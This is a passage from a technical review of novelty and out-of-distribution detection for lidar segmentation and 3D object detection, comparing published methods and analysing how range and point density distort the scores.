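Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues turn each scan into a range image with 64 rows and 2,048 columns. Each pixel holds the coordinates, intensity and range of one laser point. SalsaNext, a convolutional network, takes this image and predicts a class for every pixel. The layer before the class outputs gives each pixel a feature vector of 32 numbers.

Fitting a density to such vectors would work the same way on a detector, but a detector has no comparable vectors for single points. PointPillars has point vectors only before its first convolution, and these describe just the point and its pillar. A developer who wants point scores alongside a detector would probably have to run a second network.

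The known classes also differ. SemanticKITTI, which labels the points of KITTI scans by class, has 19 classes, including road, building, vegetation, pole and traffic sign. A density model fitted to all 19 covers much of the background that is left out of the models in the detector studies. An ordinary traffic sign belongs to one of its known classes, whereas PointPillars may label the sign as a pedestrian.

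SemanticKITTI also has an outlier class for things like trash bins, placards and animals. The segmentation studies exclude these points from training, so the loss doesn't constrain what the network computes for them. A detector, by contrast, treats an anchor over a trash bin as a negative example. For these reasons, a high AUROC on points doesn't imply a high AUROC on boxes.

Segmentation papers also define FPR-95 the other way round, as the share of known points flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unknown points. This appears in the tables below as "false alarms at 95% recall".

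### Twenty mixtures instead of one

Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues (2024) train SalsaNext and then fit one Gaussian per class to its features. Their chi-squared test on the Mahalanobis distance catches 97.6% of unknown points in SemanticKITTI and wrongly flags 3.4% of known ones. They report a precision of 96.7%, which they get from 97.60/(97.60 + 3.36), but this formula holds only if known and unknown points are equally common. If one point in 100 were unknown, the precision would be about 23%.

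Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues compute a second score from the uncertainty of the fit. The mean and covariance of each class are only estimates, and slightly different values would describe the training points almost as well. They represent the plausible values with a Gaussian distribution for the mean and an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices, for the covariance. Drawing a mean and covariance for every class gives one complete mixture, and they draw 20 mixtures. Each mixture assigns the point to a class, and the score is the entropy of the 20 assignments. The score is 0 if all 20 mixtures assign the point to "pole", and 0.69 if ten assign it to "pole" and ten to "trunk".

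Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, use this disagreement as the novelty score. They also fit the mixture differently. Each class now has two Gaussians, which treat the 32 features as independent, and all classes have equal weight in the mixture. The network and the mixture train together. An iterative algorithm updates the Gaussians, while the classification loss adjusts the network so that the Gaussians separate the classes. A finished CenterPoint would therefore need retraining to use this method. The paper describes the method as needing no retraining, which is true only of a network trained this way from the start.

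The table gives their results on SemanticKITTI, in percent, with SalsaNext as the network throughout.

| Score | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 70.41 | 76.00 | 10.90 |
| Deep ensemble (several separately trained networks) | 73.03 | 76.48 | 16.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.64 | 75.92 | 13.65 |
| ODIN | 73.74 | 75.54 | 12.45 |
| Single mixture, entropy of class probabilities | 87.62 | 48.84 | 26.14 |
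| Twenty sampled mixtures | 91.06 | 40.14 | 37.67 |

Most of the AUROC improvement comes with the single mixture, before any sampling. That row uses the entropy of the mixture's class probabilities, which isn't a feature density either. The comparison doesn't include the density score, $-\log q(v)$, so it can't show whether disagreement works better than low density.

Density and disagreement scores can give opposite answers. Suppose that, on a single feature, class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B has mean 10 and standard deviation 3. A vector at 2.8 lies almost on the boundary between the classes, so small changes in a mixture's parameters change the class it assigns, and the disagreement score is high. A vector at 100 is 30 standard deviations from B and 100 from A. Its density is practically zero, but every mixture assigns it to B, so the disagreement score is 0. Disagreement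 therefore identifies an unknown object only if its features lie between known classes, much as Cen and colleagues assumed for their learned embedding.

The score also depends on how much the sampled parameters vary. If a class had a million independent training points, the uncertainty in its mean would be a thousandth of a standard deviation, and the mixtures would agree almost everywhere. Neither paper gives figures for this variation in its description of the method.

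Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner observe that most of the remaining false alarms occur on misclassified or thin known objects, such as poles, fences and bicyclists. They give no results by range or point count.

### Learned prototypes and a gap between sensors

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) also models the features of known classes, but with a prototype for each class instead of a Gaussian. The network applies 3D convolutions to the occupied parts of space and has two output heads, each giving a vector with one entry per known class. These vectors are much closer to logits than to the 384 or 512 features used on detectors.

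In the first head, the prototype of a class is the average vector of its correctly classified training points, with more weight on confident ones. Training pulls each point towards its class prototype from the previous epoch. In the second head, it pushes the squared length of each known point's vector above a threshold $r$, which is 5 in the final version. The network never trains on unknown points, and Mosco and colleagues expect these to have shorter vectors. With $f$ and $f'$ for the vectors from the two heads, the scores are

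$$s_1 = \Big(1-\max_c \cos(f, P_c)\Big)\,\frac{H(p)}{\log C}, \qquad s_2 = \max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\lVert f'\rVert^2}{r}\Big)$$

where $P_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, $H(p)$ the entropy of the class probabilities and $C$ the number of classes. The novelty score is the average of the two, after rescaling $s_1$ to a maximum of 1. A squared length of 2, for example, gives $s_2 = 0.6$.

Vector length alone is an unreliable novelty score. On the STU validation set, $s_2$ alone falsely flags 100% of known points at 95% recall. This is probably because more than 5% of the unknown points have a squared length above 5 and therefore score exactly 0, so reaching 95% recall means flagging every point.

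Mosco and colleagues warn that length may vary with sensor resolution and that $r$ therefore needs tuning. Their warning supports the suspicion that the length factor in ALOOD partly reflects point count, although they don't measure length against range.

They also criticise STU, the dataset of unusual road objects by Nekrasov and colleagues. Its lidar has 128 beams, while their network trains on 64-beam scans from SemanticKITTI, so even ordinary cars and roads look different in the test. This difference lowers the accuracy of an ordinary segmentation network trained on SemanticKITTI, whose mean intersection over union is 65.0 on modified SemanticKITTI validation scans and 36.8 on STU.

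To avoid this gap, Mosco and colleagues insert computer models of 29 kinds of object, such as chairs, pianos and tents, into validation scans from three other datasets. They keep only the nearest point in each pixel of a range image, which gives the object the sensor's beam pattern and removes the points behind it. The object therefore casts a natural shadow, unlike those in the PointPillars test. They compute intensities from the material, the angle of the surface and the range. A score could still partly reflect the insertion.

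The next table compares their method with the largest logit from the same type of network. For the three modified datasets, the table uses the version with one inserted object per affected scan.

| Dataset | Beams | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, prototypes | AUPR-E, largest logit | AUPR-E, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STU validation | 128 | 90.92 | 95.05 | 0.97 | 27.53 |
| SemanticKITTI, modified | 64 | 88.70 | 93.36 | 2.49 | 10.60 |
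| SemanticPOSS, modified | 40 | 87.15 | 91.51 | 1.36 | 3.97 |
| nuScenes, modified | 32 | 90.82 | 89.33 | 8.14 | 6.79 |

The prototypes' AUROC falls each time the number of beams decreases, and on nuScenes their advantage over the largest logit disappears. Mosco and colleagues attribute the weak nuScenes result to its sparse scans, which make good prototypes harder to learn. The datasets also differ in their scenes, classes and amount of training data, so the number of beams may not be the only cause.

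They also report AUPR-E by range on the STU validation set, following the protocol of Nekrasov and colleagues. The two comparison scores here use a different network, Mask4Former3D.

| Range | Largest logit | Deep ensemble | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 2.25 | 7.63 | 40.77 |
| 10–20 m | 1.53 | 8.49 | 44.07 |
| 20–30 m | 1.20 | 3.42 | 5.51 |
| 30–40 m | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 40–50 m | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

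Unknown points may make up a smaller share of all points at long range, which would lower AUPR-E and could explain part of the decline. Over the whole validation set, a score with an AUROC of 54%, close to chance, has an AUPR-E of 0.05%, so about one point in 2,000 is unknown. Mosco and colleagues don't give this share for each range.

The prototypes have more than five times the ensemble's AUPR-E within 20 m, but a lower AUPR-E than the ensemble beyond 30 m. Rarity can't explain this change in ranking, since all three scores are evaluated on the same points.

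### Neural Distribution Prior

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report far better results on STU with a method that uses logits and artificial unknown objects. Their network computes two logits per known class, one for the class and one for unknown objects that resemble it. The basic score is

$$S = \log\frac{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{l_i}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{l_i}}$$

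The score is 0.11 if the known-class logits account for nine-tenths of the total, and 0.69 if they account for half. A small attention module then compares a point's logits with a learned table, which has one row of 16 numbers per logit, and multiplies the score by a weight of at least 1. This weight is meant to correct for the imbalance between common classes, such as road, and rare ones, such as bicycles. The table describes typical class outputs, so the "distribution prior" is not a density of internal features.

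Li and colleagues create unknown examples by deforming the road in the training scans. They pick a patch with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 m, raise up to 30% of its points by as much as 0.4 m in a smooth random pattern, and label the largest connected bump as unknown. They also use the unlabelled objects in the training data, but with a softer target because many of them are ordinary things like lamps and bins.

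The table shows results on the STU test set. Object recall is the share of unknown objects that the method finds after grouping flagged points into objects.

| Method | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | AUPR-E | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 84.53 | 81.49 | 0.95 | 26.14 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 | 16.75 |
| Prototypes (Mosco and colleagues) | 93.67 | 34.29 | 14.99 | – |
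| Neural Distribution Prior | 99.26 | 3.30 | 61.31 | 25.58 |

The training examples explain much of the gain. On the validation set, the full method has an AUPR-E of 74.2. Without the learned weight it still reaches 58.7, but a version trained only on the unlabelled objects reaches 2.1. In Soum-Fontez and colleagues' tests, by contrast, all the classifiers trained on artificial objects did worse than ODIN. Raised patches of road may be better training examples for STU, where the unknown objects include buckets, chairs and surfboards placed on the road, than for detecting a cart next to a pedestrian on a pavement.

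The AUROC of 99% also hides a low object recall. Li and colleagues group flagged points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours, and count an annotated object as found if its overlap with a group exceeds 50%. Neural Distribution Prior finds only about a quarter of the unknown objects, slightly fewer than the largest logit does, but it produces far fewer false alarms. The published recall and recognition scores imply that about 40% of its detections are correct, compared with about 1% for the largest logit.

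A method can have a high point-level score but low object recall because large, nearby objects have most of the points. An object at 10 m returns about 16 times as many points as the same object at 40 m, so a method that finds one such object at 10 m and misses four at 40 m has found 80% of the unknown points but 20% of the unknown objects. Li and colleagues do not report results by range, which would show whether this happens on STU.

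### A density without a network

Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, fit a density to measurements of local shape instead of learned features. For each point, they take all neighbours within 0.25 m and compute the covariance matrix of their positions. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \lambda_3$ measure how far the neighbours spread in three perpendicular directions. From these and the matching directions they derive 14 descriptors, including

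$$\text{linearity} = \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}, \qquad \text{planarity} = \frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_3}{\lambda_1}$$

A wire has linearity near 1, and a wall has planarity near 1. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair fit one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance matrix, and use the negative of the highest log density as the score. They leave out class frequencies so that points don't score higher just because their class is rare.

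They also leave out the points' coordinates. Otherwise, a point from a new area could look novel because of its location, even if its surroundings had a familiar shape. In a scan from a car, coordinates are measured from the sensor, so leaving them out would also stop the density model from using range directly.

The descriptors still depend on point density. With KITTI's lidar, a 0.25 m-radius neighbourhood on a wall facing the sensor contains about 44 points at 16 m, and the wall looks flat. At 50 m, the rows are 28 cm apart and the columns 16 cm, so the neighbourhood contains three points in a single row. Its linearity is 1, so the wall has the same descriptor as a wire.

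Some neighbourhoods have too few points to compute descriptors. In the test area of AHN3, an aerial survey of the Netherlands, this happens for 61% of the points at a radius of 0.25 m and 93% at 0.10 m. On two datasets from mapping vehicles, Paris-Lille-3D and Toronto-3D, it happens for less than 0.1% at 0.25 m. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair say that the varying point density in AHN3 adds significant noise to the score. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that point density affects a feature-density score, though this score uses simple shape measurements rather than a detector's features.

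The study tests whether high scores coincide with classification errors, not whether they detect unknown objects. It uses patches of 30 neighbouring points and treats the highest-scoring half as uncertain. With the segmentation network PointNet++, 94% of the mostly misclassified patches in Paris-Lille-3D are in the uncertain half, but only 42% are in Toronto-3D, below the 50% that random scores would give. Road markings may explain part of the poor result, because they have the same shape as the road and the study discards intensity. The score is also high for pedestrians, vehicles and thin poles, which a driving system shouldn't treat as unknown.

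### Does the dependence on range disappear?

Scoring single points removes the need for a box, but the score still depends on range through the choice of neighbourhood. As range grows, a neighbourhood of fixed size in metres contains fewer points, and one of fixed size in a range image covers a larger area. With KITTI's spacing, a patch of three by three pixels spans 18 by 10 cm at 16 m, about the size of a hand, and 90 by 50 cm at 80 m, about half a person. A network can learn to adjust for this, particularly if range is one of its inputs, but a density model with one mean per class still mixes near and far points.

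Combining point scores into object scores makes range matter again. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 5% of known points, and that these errors are independent. If one flagged point flags the whole object, the chance of a false alarm is 26% for a pedestrian with six points, 72% for one with 25 points, and nearly 100% for one with 400. Averaging the scores instead shifts the problem to objects with few points, because the average of six scores varies about eight times as much as the average of 400. Errors on the same object are not independent, so the real differences would be smaller.

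Clustering has a similar problem. With a joining radius of 20 cm, DBSCAN would group the points on a person at 16 m, where the rows are 9 cm apart, into one cluster. At 40 m, the rows are 22 cm apart, and the same person would split into seven or eight clusters of about three points each. A 50 cm radius would keep that person together, but at close range it could merge a stroller with the parent pushing it.

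A developer could avoid clustering by averaging the point scores inside each detector box. None of these studies tests this, and objects without a box would again have no score.

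## Can a score be corrected for range and point density?

There are several ways to stop a novelty score from treating distant or sparse objects as unusual. None of the four main studies of novelty scores on lidar detectors tests any of them, so the evidence comes from calculations and from experiments on related problems.

| Correction | What changes | Closest published experiment |
|---|---|---|
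| A Gaussian for each range group | The density model | Separate lidar detectors for near and far cars |
| A flow conditioned on range and point count | The density model | A flow conditioned on position in images |
| A threshold for each range group | The cut-off | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The formula for the score | Images, text and genetic data |
| Thinning near objects | The training scans | Detection accuracy on thinned lidar scans |
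| Combining scores as an object approaches | The decision rule | – |

### A Gaussian for each range group

The simplest correction is to group the known training objects by range and fit a Gaussian to each class in each group. The score of a new detection then depends only on the Gaussians for its range. Huang and colleagues, who used PointPillars, instead fitted their models to objects at all ranges together.

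In the earlier example with one feature, near cars have values around 0 and far cars around 4. A single Gaussian ranks an ordinary far car as more novel than an unknown near object at 3. With separate Gaussians for near and far cars, the far car at 4 lies at the mean of its group and scores 0. The unknown object is three standard deviations from the mean of the near cars and scores 9, so it ranks as more novel than the far car. A threshold of 3.84 accepts 95% of the cars at either range and rejects the unknown object.

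Fitting near and far cars separately also corrects for differences in spread. When far cars had 20% more variance than near ones in each of 384 directions, their squared distance averaged 452 under the pooled fit, compared with 376 for near cars. With a separate covariance matrix for each group, both averages were 384.

Fitting a separate covariance matrix for each class and range group adds many parameters. One full matrix for CenterPoint's 512-channel neck has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 free parameters. Ten classes and five range groups would need 50 such matrices, and splitting each class by range leaves fewer objects for estimating each one. The nuScenes validation set of Kösel and colleagues has 2,381 bicycles, and their reduced training set is about three times as large, which suggests about 7,000 training bicycles, or 1,400 in each of five equal groups.

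A covariance matrix estimated from too few objects also weakens the score. For Gaussian features in many dimensions, the earlier approximation for the AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{n}}\;\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{4k+4\delta}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training objects, $k$ the number of features and $\delta$ the squared distance between the means of known and unknown objects. The next table uses $k = 512$ and a shift that would give an AUROC of 90% if the developer knew the covariance exactly.

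| Training objects in the group | Average squared distance of new known objects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3,578 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 1,055 | 81% |
| 1,400 | 810 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 571 | 89% |
| 20,000 | 526 | 90% |

The training objects average 512 in every row. A separate fit to a group of 1,400 bicycles would therefore lower AUROC by about five points, which could cancel the benefit of fitting them separately. The actual loss is probably larger, because many of the vectors would come from repeated annotations of the same bicycles.

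*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) found the same problem in simulated data. With 2,000 features and 1,000 training points in each of two classes, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, even though the classes shared one covariance matrix. This case is extreme because 2,000 points are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix of that size once two class means have been fitted. With 10,000 points per class, the AUROC came closer to that of a method based on neighbouring points, whose AUROC stayed above 80%.

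Simpler versions need less data. The classes in a range group could share one covariance matrix, or the developer could keep only the 512 variances, ignoring how features vary together. Maciejewski and colleagues compared such simplifications on image benchmarks and found that none was best in every case. The simplest version keeps one covariance matrix for all ranges and divides the squared distance by its average for known objects in the same range group. This would be enough in the example with 384 features, because the far cars differ only in their overall spread.

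Grouping by range doesn't correct for occlusion, because a nearby car mostly hidden behind a van would still be compared with fully visible nearby cars. Grouping by point count as well would separate the two, but five ranges, five levels of point count and ten classes already make 250 groups.

### Conditioning a flow on range and point count

A conditional normalizing flow avoids dividing the data into groups. It uses the same coupling layers as an ordinary flow, but the networks $s$ and $t$ also take a vector $c$ as input, here the range and point count:

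$$u_{m+1:k} = v_{m+1:k}\odot\exp\big(s(v_{1:m}, c)\big) + t(v_{1:m}, c)$$

The functions $s$ and $t$ can take range and point count as extra inputs because computing the density never requires inverting either function. The flow then gives $\log p(v \mid c)$, the log density of a feature vector among known objects with that range and point count. The same network is trained on all the objects, so a car at 35 m also improves the model at 40 m.

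*CFLOW-AD* (2021) uses this design to find anomalies in images. Its flow receives each feature vector and an encoding of the vector's position in the image, so what counts as normal can vary with position. For lidar, range and point count would replace image position.

In the one-feature example, a conditional flow would give negative log densities of 0.9 for the far car and 5.4 for the near unknown object, which are much further apart than the ordinary flow's 3.2 and 3.6. It would also detect a near unknown object with a value of 4.

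*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) fits flows to object vectors from a lidar detector, but conditions them on class instead of range. The detector represents each possible object as a query, a vector of 256 numbers from which it predicts the class and box. The paper fits one flow per class to the queries that matched real objects. It then uses the density to adjust the detector's confidence and its estimate of the errors in the box.

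They aim for calibration, meaning that about 80% of boxes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. They report better calibration than standard methods on nuScenes, both on ordinary scans and under shifted conditions. This suggests that a flow can learn something useful from such vectors, though it doesn't show how well the density would rank unknown objects. Each of their flows has 32 coupling layers, like the one that failed on CenterPoint, but its networks have 32 hidden units instead of 1,024. Smaller flows for single classes might therefore train more reliably.

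Beemelmanns and colleagues also describe the queries as location-aware. If a vector contains the object's range, an ordinary flow gives a low density to cars at ranges that are rare in the training data, even if the cars look normal for their range. Conditioning the flow on range would remove this penalty.

A conditional flow still needs examples at each range and point count. Cars at 8 m with only six points are rare, so the flow would have to extrapolate from cars that are farther away or less hidden. Its density estimate could be badly wrong for such objects, and a user could not detect the error from the score.

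### A threshold for each range group

A developer can also leave the density model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each range group, so that 95% of known objects pass in each group. By contrast, Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues use a single chi-squared cut-off for lidar points at all distances.

With the single Gaussian from the one-feature example, the thresholds would be about 1.8 for near objects and 11.3 for far ones. The near unknown object scores 2.8, which is above its threshold, and the typical far car scores 5.3, which is below its threshold. But a far unknown object with a feature value of 1 would score only 0.15 because it lies close to the pooled mean of 0.4, even though it is three standard deviations from the mean of the far cars.

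| Object | Feature | One Gaussian, one threshold | One Gaussian, two thresholds | Two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical far car | 4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Unknown near object | 3 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Unknown far object | 1 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Separate thresholds equalise false alarms across ranges, but they can't detect an object that the pooled model scores as ordinary. They need little data, though. With 100 independent held-out objects in a group, the share of known objects that a threshold actually accepts has a standard deviation of only about two percentage points.

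The groups aren't essential here either. A small network could predict the average novelty score $m$ and its standard deviation $s$ for known objects from their range $r$ and point count $n$. The corrected score would be

$$S' = \frac{S - m(r,n)}{s(r,n)}$$

This needs no unknown objects and works with any score, including maximum softmax and ALOOD's.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, propose a correction that doesn't require range or point count. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training vectors, regardless of class, and subtract the squared distance to it:

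$$\text{RM}(v) = \min_c\big[d_c^2(v) - d_0^2(v)\big]$$

Here $d_c^2$ uses the mean of class $c$ and the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $d_0^2$ uses the overall mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. If a vector is unusual in a way unrelated to class, both distances increase and their difference stays about the same. Sparse scans might have this effect.

The definition makes it possible to work out exactly what cancels. The two covariance matrices are related by

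$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_c \pi_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^{\top}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$. They differ only in the directions that separate the class means, and with $C$ classes there are at most $C-1$ of these. Once the vectors are scaled by $\Sigma$, every other direction adds the same amount to both distances and disappears from the difference. On CenterPoint with ten classes, the relative distance would therefore depend on only nine combinations of the 512 features. On PointPillars with three classes, it would depend on two of 384.

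This would remove almost all of a distortion that affects every direction equally. With three classes, the gap of 76 between far and near cars in the example where far cars vary more would shrink to less than 0.5. But any sign of novelty in the other 382 directions would disappear too, and those directions were the reason for using features instead of logits. The remaining combinations determine the class probabilities under the Gaussian model, so the relative distance uses much the same information as a logit score.

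A range effect along the directions that separate the classes would remain. With only one class, as in the one-feature example, the two Gaussians are identical, so every object scores 0.

Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on a genetic sequence classifier. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Known data | Unknown data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax |
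|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Genetic sequences | Other genetic sequences | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |

The relative distance is better than the ordinary one in every row, but it is never more than 2.5 points ahead of maximum softmax, which fits the argument that it and maximum softmax use similar information. With a large image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, however, the relative distance had a lower AUROC than the ordinary one (93.09% against 94.42%). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves fewer features that don't separate the classes, so there is less to correct.

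They also applied the idea to flows by subtracting the log density under a flow fitted to all classes from the log density under a flow fitted to one class. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 76.10% to 78.34%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix and reports better results on images for both the ordinary and the relative distance.

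Similar corrections for lidar operate on the class outputs of individual points. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* scores a point by the energy gap between its positive and negative logits, partly because raw energy values are poorly calibrated. Neither this score nor the class-imbalance correction of Li and colleagues uses range.

### Does geometry improve a detector's confidence?

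The best evidence that range and point count can correct a lidar detector's scores comes from *GACE*, but it concerns confidence scores, not novelty scores. Schinagl and colleagues train a small network to recalculate each box's confidence after detection. The network's inputs are the original confidence, the box's position, size, heading and range, the side of the object that faces the sensor, the number of points in the box and statistics on their distribution. The network also uses the positions and headings of other detected objects within 40 m.

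The network learns to separate correct boxes from false ones. On Waymo, it improved all six detectors that Schinagl and colleagues tested. The table gives mean average precision weighted by heading accuracy.

| Range | PointPillars | PointPillars with GACE | CenterPoint | CenterPoint with GACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 67.59 | 70.68 | 79.12 | 80.90 |
| 30–50 m | 48.53 | 53.01 | 62.66 | 64.76 |
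| Over 50 m | 31.00 | 35.97 | 43.27 | 46.80 |
| All ranges | 51.73 | 55.73 | 64.33 | 66.76 |

The gain grows with range for both detectors. The boxes don't change, so the gain comes entirely from better confidence scores. The original scores evidently made poor use of the geometry, particularly for distant objects.

Schinagl and colleagues tested the inputs separately on the detector SECOND. The full method raised its precision by 4.94 points. Point count alone raised it by 0.84, the box properties, including range, by 1.86, and the distribution of points inside the box by 3.03. If novelty scores behave similarly, conditioning only on range and point count would miss much of the possible improvement.

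But GACE has an advantage over a novelty score because it can train on labelled errors. A detector produces thousands of false boxes on its training scans, and the annotations show which ones are false, so the network can learn directly what a bad box looks like at 60 m. A developer who corrects a novelty score has only known objects to work with, and these show what is normal at 60 m but not what an unknown object looks like there.

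Other systems also account for range. When *CIA-SSD* (2020) merges overlapping boxes, it applies more smoothing at long range, where predicted boxes fluctuate more. *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) uses range or point count in an uncertainty score used to select scans for human labelling. On KITTI, its detector was as accurate with 24% of the labelled scans as with all of them.

### What does the box add to a novelty score?

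Kösel and colleagues report that the box parameters cut ALOOD's FPR-95 from 47.72% to 37.30% and raised its AUROC from 87.83% to 90.05%. In their earlier classifier, the FPR-95 fell only from 39.51% to 38.97% and the AUROC didn't improve.

The box includes position, size and heading, so neither result isolates the effect of range, but ALOOD's design suggests that size matters more. The box parameters pass only through linear layers, so they add a weighted sum to each class's score. If that sum increases as an object moves away in front of the car, it must decrease as an object moves away behind it. Taking the highest of the ten class scores allows some dependence on range in all directions, but only when a different class has the highest score on each side. A weighted sum can represent the effect of length, width and height much better than the effect of range.

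The earlier classifier is a three-layer network that could compute range from the coordinates, but adding them improved its results only slightly. It may already have learned the object's size and range from the neck features. Repeating both experiments with only the range, and then with only the three dimensions, would settle the question.

### Thinning near objects

A developer could make near objects look more like distant ones instead of correcting the score. Corral-Soto and colleagues thin the points differently in five rings around the sensor. They search for the best settings over 500 brief training runs, each on a small part of the data. Reducing the angular resolution in this way raised mean average precision by an average of 1.57 points on ONCE and 0.96 on Waymo across four detectors. They did not test the method on unknown objects.

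Thinning the points on nearby cars could solve a density model's shortage of distant examples. Keeping every fourth row and column of points on a car at 10 m leaves about one-sixteenth of them, roughly as many as on a car at 40 m. Adding these thinned cars to the far group would provide many more vectors for estimating its covariance. They would still differ from real distant cars, because the sensor sees a nearby car from a steeper angle and the surrounding ground has more points. PointPillars also receives each point's coordinates, so the developer would have to move the thinned car to the greater distance.

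Thinning the scans at test time would also be a mistake, because thinning that doesn't depend on the object's class can only remove information. Any score computed from a thinned scan can also be computed from the full scan by thinning it first, so the best possible score on the full scan is at least as good. Thinning can still improve a particular detector or density model, because these don't use the full scan perfectly.

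The same limit applies to every correction, because none of them can recover a shape that six points don't show. Suppose that each laser point provides one independent measurement with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is 0 for pedestrians and 0.2 for an unknown object of the same size. A score that adds up the measurements would have the following AUROCs:

| Range | Points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
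| 10 m | 400 | 99.8% |
| 40 m | 25 | 76% |
| 80 m | 6 | 64% |

This score is already the best possible at each range. A separate threshold at 80 m could keep false alarms at 5%, but it would still miss most unknown objects.

### Combining scores as an object approaches

More scans can provide the missing points. A car approaching a standing person at 50 km/h, with a lidar that makes ten scans per second, records about 29 scans between 80 m and 40 m. Together they contain about 360 points on the person, nearly as many as a single scan at 10 m. The rows of beams also move across the person as the range decreases, so later scans reach places that earlier ones missed. But the scans are far from independent, because they mostly show the same side of the person.

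Scores from different scans need a correction for range before they can be combined. Otherwise, if the score falls for every object as it gets closer, an unknown object would look increasingly familiar. One solution is to convert each score to a percentile among known objects at the same range, then give more weight to scans with more points. An unknown cart might be at the 60th percentile at 80 m and the 99th at 15 m, while most pedestrians would stay at typical percentiles at every distance.

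This takes time the car may not have. At 130 km/h, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows by 7 m/s² needs about 111 m to stop. A person at that range returns about three points. The method also gains much less when the object doesn't get closer, as with an unusual trailer that stays 60 m ahead in the same lane.

### When the point count is the evidence

Conditioning on point count can also remove a real sign of novelty. The joint density of a feature vector $v$ and point count $n$ at range $r$ splits into two parts:

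$$\log p(v, n \mid r) = \log p(v \mid n, r) + \log p(n \mid r)$$

A flow conditioned on point count ignores how unusual the count itself is. Suppose a wire shopping cart has the outline of a person. At 10 m, 400 beams reach it, but three-quarters pass through the mesh, so it returns only 100 points, which is unusually few for an object of that size at that range. The conditional flow compares the cart only with known objects that also return 100 points at 10 m, such as partly hidden pedestrians, so the low count no longer makes it look novel.

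Adding the second part back would restore this evidence, but it would also raise the score of every partly hidden pedestrian. The developer could avoid this by conditioning on the number of beams that reach the box instead of the number that return from it. If a van blocks 300 of the 400 beams, only 100 reach the pedestrian and nearly all of them return. For the cart, all 400 reach the box and 100 return. The developer can count these beams from the scan, because a beam that ends on the van can't have reached the pedestrian, and one that ends on a wall behind the cart must have passed through the cart's box. But dark paint also weakens returns, so an ordinary black car could still look unusual.
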